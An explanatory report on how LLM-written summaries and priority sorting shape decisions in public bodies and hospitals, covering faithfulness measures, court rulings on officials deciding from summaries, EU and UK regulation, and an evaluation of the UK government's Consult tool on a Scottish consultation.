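# AI Summaries and Priority Sorting in Government and Medicine: What Officials and Clinicians Read, and How to Check It

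## What summaries and priority sorting do in a decision

Public bodies and hospitals have begun to use large language models to prepare the material their staff use to make decisions. A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in reply to an instruction; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Officials use LLMs to summarize replies to a public consultation or the transcript of a long interview, and clinicians use them to summarize a patient's chart. Staff also use LLMs for triage, which means sorting items by urgency or relevance. An LLM marks a letter, a patient's message or a safety report as urgent or routine, and staff open the urgent ones first and may not read the others at all.

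A person usually still makes the decision and signs it, but works from a page or two that a machine wrote, or from the top of a queue that a machine sorted. That person may never see what the machine left out, reworded or placed at the bottom.

### From a long file to a short text

The *source record* is the full file, transcript, chart or set of responses that a summary is made from. A one-page summary of a 50-page interview transcript (roughly 15,000 words) has room for about one word in forty, so it leaves out most of the facts. The facts it keeps lose detail. For example, two visits to a doctor in March and one in April become "several visits in spring". The summary's sentences usually don't appear in the transcript.

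An LLM does all of this as it writes. It produces text a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the file, the instruction and the words already written. Unless the designers add one, there is no separate step that lists the important facts and checks that each appears in the summary. The instruction therefore matters a good deal. "Summarize this interview" and "summarize whatever bears on the applicant's safety" can produce quite different summaries of the same transcript. When the material is too long to handle at once, developers often split it, have the model summarize each part, and then have it summarize the summaries, so a fact has to be selected twice to reach the final version.

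A search tool, unlike a summary, returns passages that already exist. An officer who searches the transcript for "partner" gets the applicant's own words and sees where each passage appears. Searches miss things too (she may have said "my ex"), but the officer at least knows what they searched for. In a summary, what matters has been selected before the officer has asked anything. Some products attach a page reference to every sentence of the summary, which makes it much easier to check what is there, but these references don't point to what was left out.

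### Four stages, and where the human stands

The engineering psychology paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of people and machines into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from a machine that gives no help to one that acts alone, so a single system may be highly automated at one stage and not at all at another. The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. It started from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

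When a council receives a complaint about a care home, staff open the letter (stage one), work out what it amounts to (stage two), decide whether to uphold it (stage three) and write to the family or order a repayment (stage four). Triage belongs to stage one, and its effect depends on staffing as much as on the model. Suppose 300 letters arrive each day and staff can read 200. If the software ranks the letters and staff start from the top, 100 are left unread and are ranked the next day alongside 300 new ones. A letter that keeps ranking below the newer arrivals is never opened. In a quiet month, when staff clear the queue every evening, the same software with the same settings changes only the order in which letters are read.

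Summarizing belongs mostly to stage two, because it turns raw material into an account of what the material means. It also takes over part of stage one, because someone who reads the summary instead of the file gets only the information the summary includes. For example, the UK Home Office has a tool that summarizes asylum interviews, and a caseworker makes the decision.

"The human decides" can accurately describe stage three even when a machine has shaped most of what the human knows. The official is free to say yes or no, and no software has recommended either. Yet an official who would have said yes after reading the full file may say no after reading the summary. An auditor who looks only at the official's reasoning will find nothing wrong, because the reasoning was sound given the summary. Stage three also overlaps with the earlier stages. A "low priority" label is close to a recommendation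 to do nothing, and a summary that contains the words "her account was inconsistent" already includes part of the judgment the official is supposed to make.

The value of review depends on whether the person at stage three can correct errors from stages one and two. *Nominal review* is sign-off by someone who lacks the time, the access to the source or the authority to change the result. *Meaningful review* can detect the system's errors and does change results when they are wrong. Time and access may still not be enough, because people show *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experimenters have also looked for this bias in reviewers of AI-written text. Aviation had a version of this problem long before LLMs. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, requires designers to give users an active role at every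 level of automation because awareness "cannot be sustained passively". It warns that less involvement may weaken people's understanding of important information and, in the long run, their skills. Those rules are for operators watching a live system, whose position differs somewhat from that of a caseworker with a stack of files. But an official who has stopped reading transcripts may likewise lose the sense of what a transcript usually contains.

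### The fact on page 37

In an invented case, a woman asks her council for emergency housing, and the transcript of her interview with an officer runs to 50 pages. Eight facts in it bear on the decision. The first seven are that she has two children, the younger has asthma, the flat is damp, her employer cut her hours in May, she owes £1,900 in rent, her tenancy ends in November, and she has no relatives with a spare room. The eighth appears once, on page 37, in the middle of an answer about something else: last week her former partner, who still has a key, let himself in at night and threatened her. Under this council's rules, only a person who is in danger at home gets a place the same day.

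An LLM writes a twelve-sentence summary. Every sentence is true, including "She separated from her partner in the spring." The summary includes the first seven facts but omits the eighth. A second officer, who did not conduct the interview, reads it and puts her on the ordinary waiting list.

The *support rate* is the share of a summary's statements that the source record supports, here 12 out of 12, or 100%. *Coverage* is the share of the source's decision-relevant facts that appear in the summary, here 7 out of 8, or 88%. The missing fact is an *omission*. Coverage counts every fact equally, so a respectable score like 88% can hide an important omission. Leaving out the asthma would have given the same score as leaving out the man with the key.

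If the model adds a thirteenth sentence saying that she has twice reported the damp to the council, and the transcript contains nothing of the kind, that sentence is an *unsupported statement*, often called a hallucination. The support rate falls to 12 out of 13, or 92%, although the new sentence probably changes nothing in the decision. The summary without that sentence scored 100%, even though it led to her return to a flat where she was in danger.

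*Framing* is wording, order or emphasis that changes the impression a reader gets from the same facts. "She admits to rent arrears of £1,900" and "She fell £1,900 behind after her employer cut her hours" can both be true to the transcript. Neither would lower the support rate, but the first makes her sound like a bad tenant.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a summary says only what its source supports and keeps what matters for the decision. Both parts are necessary, because a summary of one true sentence has a perfect support rate even if it omits most of what matters. Coverage alone isn't enough either, since the full transcript would score perfectly without being any shorter to read.

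The second officer could have suspected the omission only from outside knowledge, such as knowing that experienced interviewers always ask about safety. The rest of the summary is consistent without the missing information, and the line about the separation even seems to close the subject of the partner. A careful reader can sometimes spot a false statement without opening the transcript, because two lines contradict each other, as they would if one said the tenancy ended in November and another called it permanent. A false statement may also conflict with the application form or simply seem odd. A template with a compulsory line on safety at home would help somewhat, because the model would have to fill it in. If it wrote "She raised no concerns", somebody could find the error, but only by opening the transcript. A template also covers only the subjects its designers thought of.

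Measuring coverage takes still more work, because a person has to read all 50 pages and list the important facts. That list is a *reference standard*, the human judgement or fact list that testers score a summary against. Two housing officers may write different lists, so the coverage score can depend on whose list is used.

The usual measure for triage and labeling is the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed labels and wrongly added ones. Suppose experienced staff consider 50 letters in a batch urgent. The model marks 40 as urgent, and 30 of those are among the 50. Its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/50, or 0.6. The F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. Like coverage, the F1 score counts each of the 20 urgent letters that the model marked as routine equally, whether the letter concerns a late refund or a child at risk.

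Framing is harder to score because each wording may be defensible on its own. A *paired test* avoids this problem by running the model on two versions of a record that differ in one attribute and comparing the outputs. For example, one could change the mother in the transcript to a father, keep everything else the same, and check whether the summary still uses "admits" when describing his arrears.

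### Why institutions adopt these tools

Government offices and hospitals use summaries and priority sorting to save reading time. A careful reader needs an hour or more for a 50-page transcript, a public consultation can bring in thousands of free-text replies, and hospital charts grow with every admission. When staff can't keep up, a backlog forms, and people wait for housing, a ruling or an answer from their doctor.

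People have also begun using LLMs to write to government, which gives officials more to read. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (mySociety, 2026) points out that effort has long rationed access to the state. Fewer people object to planning applications, write to their representatives or answer consultations than otherwise might, because doing so takes time or expertise. LLMs remove much of that effort, and the paper warns that new and unconsidered forms of rationing may replace it. A triage model used to sort an overfull queue could easily become one of them.

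The broadest evidence comes from *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which searched 12 countries for services where demand had surged and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the surge to the public's use of AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met the criteria. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90% of those cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters in a set of German social court cases were over 4,000 pages long. Usually, people had an LLM write legally sophisticated text and then submitted it manually.

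Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, and some of the volumes they track began rising before ChatGPT appeared. Officials can spot AI-written prose more easily than AI help with a short form, which probably inflates the share of cases involving long text. The strain the study found was still moderate.

British reports from 2026 suggest the same trend, though it is again uncertain which complaints were written with AI. Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales noted an increase in social services complaints that were likely written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in the courtroom*, cited a BBC report of August 2026 on the burden of AI-written complaints on schools and councils. It added that AI-written claims in litigation often look formidable but fail to connect the alleged breach to any damage. A legal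 director at the same firm, quoted in Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*, thought that complaints were a symptom of poor relations between parents and schools. If she is right, processing complaints faster will not address their cause.

Public bodies can't simply ignore long AI-drafted complaints and requests. An article in the trade journal Local Government Lawyer noted that public bodies have a legal duty to consider them properly, and that AI helps people who used to struggle with formal letters. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information requests, announced its guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* in May 2026 in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests*. Practitioners had told the ICO that AI-drafted requests can be very long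 and repetitive and can obscure what the requester wants. Authorities must still answer these requests if they are valid, though they may refuse some that are excessively burdensome or repeated. The ICO lists quicker triage as a possible benefit of AI for authorities, and it tells authorities that use AI to summarize complicated documents for disclosure to check the result.

In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the AI-driven surge in submissions with AI tools, mostly for a single step such as gauging sentiment across many public comments. In 14, they made submitting harder, for instance with identity checks or limits on access. Schools Week counted around 40 schools that use an AI-assisted tool called Companion to process complaints.

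A citizen's complaint can pass through two models before an official reads it, one that drafts it and one that summarizes it. Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint*, a page of advice from a London borough, warns residents that an AI draft can add needless detail, mask their vulnerabilities and hide what really matters to them. If the council then ran such a complaint through a summarizer, the summary could omit the one important fact because the draft had buried it in needless detail.

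### The human summary as the baseline

None of this shows that an LLM's summary is worse than what it replaces. Officials seldom read everything even before these tools existed. Ministers decide from briefings that junior staff prepare, governments hire contractors to sort consultation replies into themes, and junior doctors write discharge notes at the end of long shifts. They all leave things out and choose words that sway the reader. A tired officer who skims the first 20 pages of the transcript also misses page 37, and the officer's own interview note might contain "admits" too. In a service with a long backlog, the realistic alternative to a summary may be that nobody opens the file until next year.

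Summaries written by junior colleagues and by LLMs each have advantages. A colleague who wrote the summary has read the whole transcript, so the deciding officer can ask whether anything was worrying, and the colleague may remember a detail the summary left out. The officer can also put follow-up questions to an LLM if the system keeps the transcript available, but someone has to think of the question. Human errors vary with the person and the day, whereas one model with one instruction may make the same kind of omission in thousands of files. Repeated errors are easier to find and correct, though. Testers can run a model on the same 500 transcripts as often as they like, changing the instruction between runs, which would be impractical with a team of people.

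A fair comparison would give the same files to the model and to the staff who do the job now, working under their usual time pressure, and score both against the same list of facts. Comparing the model with an ideal reader who has plenty of time sets too high a standard. A test that counts only false sentences is too lenient, since a human summary and a machine summary of this interview could both pass it and both leave out page 37.

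## What the law requires of officials who decide from a summary

Ministers and senior officials have always had staff to read for them, so courts were ruling on decisions made from summaries long before LLMs. Judges in the United States, Australia and England have reached roughly the same rule. An official may rely on a summary, but a court can undo the decision if the summary left out something the official had to consider.

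### The Secretary and the 10,000 pages

The American rule comes from a dispute over stockyard fees. The Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921 let the US Secretary of Agriculture cap market agencies' fees for buying and selling livestock, but only after a "full hearing". In June 1933 the Secretary signed an order capping fees at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had taken the testimony, and an acting secretary had heard the oral argument. The agencies brought fifty suits against the order, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew of the case only from talking to his staff. The trial court struck out these allegations.

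In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court reinstated livestock market agencies' claims that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without hearing or reading the evidence. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that courts can treat the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive only on the assumption that whoever made them had weighed the evidence. He compared this duty to a judge's and wrote, "The one who decides must hear." He allowed an examiner to take the evidence, the parties to argue in writing, and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyze the evidence, so long as the deciding officer then considers and appraises the evidence behind the findings. Hughes did not specify how thorough that appraisal has to be.

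He also limited the rule to proceedings that resemble a trial, as opposed to ordinary executive action. By that distinction, a caseworker who decides one person's claim from the claimant's testimony is more like the Secretary in the stockyards case than a minister choosing a policy is.

The case went back for trial, and the Secretary testified about what he had done. He had read parts of the record, which held about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits, to get a general sense of it. He had also taken the companies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read. The department's Bureau of Animal Industry had drafted 180 findings, which he accepted after changing a few rates. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his own conclusion, he said it represented "my own independent reactions to the findings of the men" in the Bureau. An official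 who had worked from an LLM's summary could truthfully give much the same answer.

The US Supreme Court struck down the Secretary's order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938) because the Bureau had in effect prosecuted the case, and the companies first saw its findings when the final order arrived. The department had refused their request for a draft report that they could answer. The justices were willing to assume that the Secretary understood the evidence, and did not fault him for reading too little. A month later, when they denied the government's request for a rehearing, they described the fault differently, saying that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings from his own consideration of the evidence. It is therefore a little unclear whether showing the companies a draft would have been enough to save the order.

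The dispute, now over half a million dollars in fees held by the trial court, reached the US Supreme Court for the fourth time in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The agencies' lawyers had again questioned the Secretary, this time about how he studied the record and consulted his subordinates. The justices held that the trial court should not have allowed those questions. Judges do not have to account for how carefully they read the papers in a case, and Justice Felix Frankfurter thought courts owed administrators the same respect. Officials still had to consider the evidence, but challengers lost the most direct way of proving that they hadn't. Outside exceptional cases, such as a strong showing of bad faith, an American litigant can't ask an official whether she read the transcript.

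### Letters that never reached the minister

In Australia the missing fact was the location of a uranium deposit. The mining company Peko-Wallsend had an interest in the deposit, called Ranger 68, in the Alligator Rivers region of the Northern Territory. Aboriginal people had made two land claims there, according to a law journal's note on the case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986). A land commissioner recommended a grant of land and, as the statute required, commented on the harm it might do to others. He based his comments on the wrong location for the deposit, partly because the company had been vague about it at the hearing. The company later sent the government letters explaining that the deposit was inside the recommended area. When officials briefed the minister who was to decide, they did not mention these letters, and he approved the grant.

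All five judges of the High Court of Australia found against the minister in 1986. Chief Justice Harry Gibbs accepted that no minister can read every paper and wrote that it "would not be unreasonable for him to rely on a summary" (quoted in the case summary *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*). Staff may leave out insignificant facts. But a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact has failed to take that fact into account, and his decision doesn't satisfy the statute. The letters in the department's files did not help the minister in this case. In Justice Anthony Mason's view, he had to decide on the most current material that he or his department held.

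A challenger has to show that the law obliged the official to consider the omitted matter. Where the statute doesn't list the relevant considerations, judges infer them from its subject, scope and purpose. Mason added that a decision can stand if the neglected factor was too minor to have changed the result. In the invented housing case, leaving out the damp might not invalidate the decision, but leaving out the former partner with a key probably would, because under the council's own rules the decision depends on danger at home.

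The High Court of Australia returned to the subject in 2024 in *McQueen*, ruling that a minister could refuse to restore a man's cancelled visa without reading the man's own representations. The law firm Norman Waterhouse told its local government clients about the ruling in *Does a decision-maker need to read all relevant documents*, because councils and their chief executives also work from staff summaries. On the firm's reading, the official's summary must be accurate.

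### What ministers must know before a ban

The English case concerned kava, a plant from the Pacific islands that people take to relax. Reports had linked kava products to liver damage, and the UK banned them in December 2002. Ministers had authorized two measures, one on medicinal sales and one on food. A trade body then won permission to challenge the ban, as NutraIngredients reported in *NAHS takes Government to court over kava ban* (2003). The trade body's main complaint, according to the case digest Casemine, was that the ministers had acted without knowing about relevant material.

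In the Court of Appeal in 2005, the government's lawyers argued that because civil servants act in a minister's name, whatever they knew counted as known to the minister. This would have made most briefings legally irrelevant, and Lord Justice Stephen Sedley rejected it. He thought it would embarrass government and the courts if a minister could lawfully decide a matter he knew nothing about because someone in the department knew all about it. He did not require ministers to know everything, only enough to make an informed decision, and the research missing from this briefing was not important enough to overturn the ban. The trade body lost where the mining company had won, mostly because the information missing from its case was less important.

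The English judges' remark about the briefing matters more for LLMs than the result does. They had not seen the briefing itself, because the parties had agreed on a description of it. They were unhappy about that, and *National Association of Health Stores and Another*, a published summary of the ruling, quotes them as saying that if the parties had disagreed, "we would have required the briefing to be produced". In the United States, judges rarely let a lawyer question the official, and even such a briefing can be hard to get, since agencies often withhold internal memoranda as part of their private deliberations.

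### Taking consultation replies into account

English law applies a related standard to public consultations. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides. Sedley, then a barrister, proposed these requirements in *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures, and the judge adopted them. Lawyers call them the Gunning principles, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed them in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* in 2014.

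Haringey council had consulted residents about cutting council tax relief for people on low incomes. It lost because its consultation papers gave a misleading picture of the alternatives, so the judgment offers little guidance on how a body must read the replies. Councillors usually work from an officer's report on the responses, and "conscientiously" does not mean that they must open each one. The word describes an attitude, however, and a good attitude can't recover something the report omits. If one resident out of 4,000 points out that the proposed site floods every winter, and an LLM sorts replies into themes by how often they occur, councillors may study the themes with great care and approve a site that floods. (US agencies, which have a duty to answer significant comments on proposed rules, face a similar problem.)

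### When nobody knows what the model left out

Gibbs's test applies to LLM summaries with almost no adjustment. Under it, a court looks at what the minister failed to consider, so it does not matter whether a careless official or a model left the letters out. A department also could not defend itself by showing that its tool has high coverage on average, because a court reviews a single file.

Proving the omission is harder. Peko-Wallsend knew that it had written letters and could look for them in the brief, and the health stores knew which research they cared about. A person whose interview an LLM has summarized may not know that a summary exists. If she can get it, she is probably the best person to check it, because she knows her own story. Her lawyers could argue, at least by analogy with the 1938 *Morgan* ruling, that she should see the summary before the decision. The woman in the housing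 case would have noticed at once that the twelve sentences left out her former partner's visit. This check takes little effort, but she must be able to read the summary and be willing to correct an official. It works less well for consultations, because respondents can look for their own point but cannot know what everyone else wrote.

A civil servant who leaves a letter out of a brief can explain in a witness statement that she read it and thought it unimportant, and lawyers can challenge her reasons. An LLM can generate an explanation afterwards, but that would be new text, not a record of why it left a fact out. The department can, however, preserve the summary as the official saw it, the instruction given to the model, the model version and the source record. If it keeps none of these, the briefing that the English judges wanted to see no longer exists.

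A lawyer could also argue about whether software counts as one of Hughes's "competent subordinates". The larger difficulty is that his opinion rejected the idea that one official could examine the evidence while another, who had not considered it, made the findings. When a caseworker reads only an LLM's summary, no official has examined the evidence. The department would reply that an LLM is a tool, like an index, and that the caseworker considers the evidence through it. That reply is fairly convincing when the software directs her to passages in the transcript, but much less so when she reads the software's text instead of the transcript.

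### The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks

Courts step in only after someone challenges a bad decision, whereas the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the tools in advance. It imposes duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, including helping public authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and assess the reliability of evidence.

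Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and meets at least one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The law firm Freshfields notes that providers make this classification themselves. They can't use the exemption for a system that profiles people, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

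A summary of an asylum interview looks preparatory, since a caseworker still has to assess the claim. But it also supplies most of what the caseworker knows, so it can strongly influence the outcome. The Act's preamble lists indexing, searching, text processing and the translation of initial documents as examples of preparatory work. "Text processing" could include summarizing, but summarizing deliberately omits facts, unlike indexing, searching and translation.

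In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, providers must read the exemptions from the high-risk category narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Data Protection Report, in *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), quotes the Commission's statement that human involvement in the decision "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", since it doesn't change what the system is for. The kind of involvement may still help a provider show that a task is preparatory.

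The draft also makes it difficult to avoid the high-risk category by splitting a tool into components. As Freshfields reads it, a component stays outside the category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that a system is not exempt if it is part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. On that reading, a summarizer whose output goes directly to a caseworker is probably high-risk. Software that files documents by type has a stronger case for exemption than software that sorts them by urgency, which affects whose claim an official reads first.

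None of this is binding yet. The final guidelines are scheduled for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The high-risk duties for asylum systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but the legal news site Mondaq reported that EU negotiators agreed in principle in May to postpone them. ITPro gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For now, a European asylum office can use a summarizer without meeting those duties, though data protection law already applies.

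That law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so having a person make the final decision may not avoid the restriction. A score is much closer to a verdict than a summary is, so it is uncertain how far this reasoning applies to summaries.

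### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on automated decisions that significantly affect people, but it kept safeguards for them. The organization must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. These safeguards, in force since February 2026, apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not define "meaningful", beyond telling organizations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, but it let ministers add detail through regulations.

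The regulator, the ICO, has described the standard in more practical terms in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it put under review when the Act passed. Under the guidance, reviewers must do more than make a token gesture. They need the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and they should weigh up that recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. For an interview summary, the input data is the transcript. A caseworker who never opens the transcript may have full authority to disagree with the summary but no reason to do so, which makes her review nominal.

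Yet the statutory test concerns involvement in *taking the decision*, which is only the third of the stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. A caseworker who chooses an outcome after reading only a summary has taken part in that stage, so the department can argue that the safeguards don't apply. How far the law also covers the summary is unresolved for the Home Office's asylum tools, on which lawyers produced an opinion in 2026. Under the older case law, a caseworker's decision may be unlawful if the summary left out something she had to consider, even if her involvement is meaningful under the Act.

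## The UK government's Consult tool and the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures

Consult uses an LLM to sort written responses to UK public consultations into themes, then counts the responses under each theme. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), an engineering team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it as part of Humphrey, a set of tools for the civil service. i.AI estimates that the government runs 500 to 600 consultations a year and that some draw more than 100,000 responses. The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult live, in early 2025, on a consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal.

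Consult summarises responses in a ranked table of themes rather than in prose. An official who reads that 318 people raised one concern and six raised another can still miss something by relying on that summary. The Scottish trial is unusually informative because staff read every answer and corrected the tool's labels, and i.AI published counts of the corrections.

### How Consult builds its list of themes

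Without Consult, staff read a sample of the answers, draft a list of themes from it, and then read every answer and mark which themes it mentions. Departments often pay contractors up to £100,000 per consultation to do this. Consult also drafts a list of themes and then marks which themes each answer mentions, but it drafts the list from all the answers.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), i.AI's own report on the Scottish trial, describes the first stage as topic modeling, a general term for finding recurring subjects in a large set of texts. Consult does this by giving a series of instructions to an LLM, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o according to *Consult*, DSIT's May 2025 transparency record. The model first labels each answer as for or against the proposal. The software groups answers with the same label into batches, and the model lists the themes it finds in each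 batch. These lists overlap, so the model merges similar themes into a much shorter list and rewords them neutrally. ThemeFinder, the open-source package that contains these steps, also has an optional step that cuts the list to a target number of themes, according to its page on PyPI, a public library of software.

The batches are meant to avoid problems that a London local government team had when it tried pasting answers into a chatbot. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* reports that the themes changed from one query to the next and that some answers dropped out of the analysis.

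Policy staff then edit and approve the list. In Scotland, for each question, four of them read the short list, a longer list from before the final merge, and example answers for each theme. They started with three examples per theme and moved to ten because three weren't enough to judge by. They could merge, split, rename or add themes, and an i.AI engineer made the changes. They went through several rounds before everyone agreed. They split a theme on "all protected characteristics", the traits that equality law covers, into one theme for each characteristic. They also picked out some less common themes from the long list because they thought them particularly important, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. The final lists had between 10 and 18 themes per question.

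In the second stage, an LLM assigns each answer to any themes on the approved list that fit. Six Scottish reviewers divided the answers among themselves to check the LLM's work. They saw one answer at a time beside the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, then changed any ticks that seemed wrong and saved the result. Consult and the reviewers could also choose "Other", for a reason that no theme covered, or "No Reason Given".

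### What the reviewers changed

The consultation asked six questions with free-text answers and received 2,207 responses, 2,075 of them from individuals and the rest from organizations. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of the answers they checked. The average F1 score was 0.76.

Makinson and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each answer and then averaged the scores. For example, if Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer decides that A, B and C are correct, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and the F1 score is 0.8. If they agree completely on a second answer, it scores 1, and the average is 0.9. The calculation leaves out answers to which neither Consult nor the reviewer assigned a theme.

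Consult was usually either exactly right or quite far off, which the average doesn't show. If 60% of answers score 1 and the overall average is 0.76, the other 40% must average about 0.4. This is approximate because the 60% may include answers that the score leaves out. An answer scores 0.4 if, for example, Consult chose A and B and the reviewer chose B, C and D.

Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. Adding a theme corrects an omission and removing one corrects an unsupported statement, so more than two-thirds of the corrections were for omissions. In the published figures for question 2, Consult assigned 960 themes to the answers. Reviewers removed 148 and added 216, for a total of 1,028. They therefore kept 85% of the themes Consult assigned, which is roughly its support rate, and Consult had found 79% of the final 1,028, which is roughly its coverage.

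Officials told the BBC that invented information would not be a major problem because the tool's task was so limited. That is mostly right, because a model choosing from a fixed list of themes can't make up a new fact. It can still choose the wrong theme or miss one that applies.

### Testing the "nearly identical" claim

On 14 May 2025 ministers announced the trial's results in a UK government press release, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, which described the tool as "providing nearly identical results to officials". The reviewers in this trial corrected labels that Consult had already chosen, and nobody labeled the answers from scratch. The BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* was therefore wrong to report that the comparison was with human experts "working in parallel".

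The claim that the results were "nearly identical" refers to the ranking of themes by how many answers mention them. Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about which themes come first than about exact counts. On question 2, no theme moved more than one place after the corrections, but the first two themes swapped. Consult had counted 318 answers for theme A and 277 for theme B, and the corrected counts were 250 and 329. An official using the uncorrected table would therefore have been wrong about what people said most often. On four of the other five questions, one theme moved by four or five places, and a five-place move can easily take a theme into or out of the top five. Most themes moved much less, by about one place on average. "Nearly identical" fairly describes most of the ranking, but not the labels on individual answers, 40% of which reviewers changed.

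The agreement may also be too high because the reviewers saw Consult's ticks before they had formed their own view. Agreeing took one click, while disagreeing meant searching a list of up to 18 themes for something the tool had missed. Automation bias would raise the score in this setup, but the size of the effect can't be calculated from the score alone. Having some reviewers start with empty boxes would have made it possible to measure it.

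Makinson and colleagues defend the 0.76 by comparing it with agreement between people. They report that two human reviewers had an F1 score of 0.81 with each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time. But those figures come from an earlier evaluation, which used different answers and a different list of themes. DSIT's record appears to describe the same test, since it gives the same 62%. Two policy advisers each labeled 600 answers from an old consultation, and a senior adviser's labels served as the reference standard. The advisers matched the senior adviser on 70% to 73% of themes, and Consult on 62%. DSIT notes that this measure gives no credit for partial matches, but that applies to the advisers as well as the tool. Consult therefore did somewhat worse than both advisers in a test where people apparently chose the themes themselves.

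### Where a point can drop out

As an invented example, suppose a nurse on a Scottish island writes that the proposed rules would leave her patients a ferry ride away from anyone allowed to treat a bad reaction to filler. The model may not list her point as a theme, because nobody else in her batch of responses makes it. If it does list it, the next step may merge it into "access in rural areas". Staff may then remove that theme, or combine it with another, to keep the list short. If they keep it, an LLM assigns her answer to it, and the table correctly shows that 11 people mentioned rural access, which puts the theme near the bottom. An official can still find her point about emergencies by opening her answer in the dashboard, but nothing in the table would prompt them to open it.

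"Other" is meant for points that the list doesn't cover. Consult used it 47 times, and reviewers' corrections raised the total to 793. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", or roughly 240 answers, they also removed "No Reason Given" because they had found a reason where Consult had recorded none.

The 793 included answers that were simply negative, and some that reviewers had marked "Other" by mistake because they overlooked a theme already on the list. When reviewers went back to these answers, they often found that the long list had covered the point. The model had identified many of the missing themes, but either the final merge or staff sign-off had removed them. The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less, and they recommended this approach to other departments.

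That advice seems only half right. It would have saved some themes, but it would not have added a point the model never listed, and staff had also improved the list by splitting the theme on protected characteristics. Makinson and colleagues suggest starting from the longer list and testing the labeling on a sample before anyone approves the themes. Both changes would probably help more, because staff would find the gaps while they could still fix them. In the trial, staff worried that the list had to be perfect because nobody could edit it after sign-off. They also found the process exhausting, and i.AI concluded that it would not be sustainable for future consultations.

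A theme that survives all this can still be missed if officials read only the top five. The Scottish team deliberately kept some rarer themes, but someone has to recognize that a rare theme is important, and ranking themes by frequency does little to help.

### What counts in the tool's favor

The reviewers changed 40% of the results, so they were not simply approving them. They also had enough time to read the answers. The median review took 23 seconds, and answers reviewed in 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which most adults can read in about 12 seconds. Reviewers spent over a minute on answers that averaged 138 words, and made more changes to them. The review was meaningful, though the pre-ticked boxes probably made it less careful than it could have been.

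People also make errors in this work. They disagree about what an answer means, and in DSIT's earlier test the two advisers made procedural errors in 29 of 1,200 cases, such as skipping part of an answer or putting a label in the wrong place. Consult made no procedural errors. It also drafted its themes from every answer, whereas a team short of time drafts them from a sample and may never look for a theme missing from that sample.

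Reviewers told the evaluators that Consult reduced bias because it didn't start from their own expectations of what people would write. i.AI didn't measure this, and it interviewed only a handful of staff, who worked for the department whose proposals were under discussion. The claim is plausible, however. Consult had its own tendencies, but they were visible in counts of the reviewers' corrections. On question 2, theme A, which Consult assigned too often, made up more than half of the themes reviewers removed, and theme B made up nearly a third of those they added. An engineer can rewrite the description of theme A and run Consult on all the responses again.

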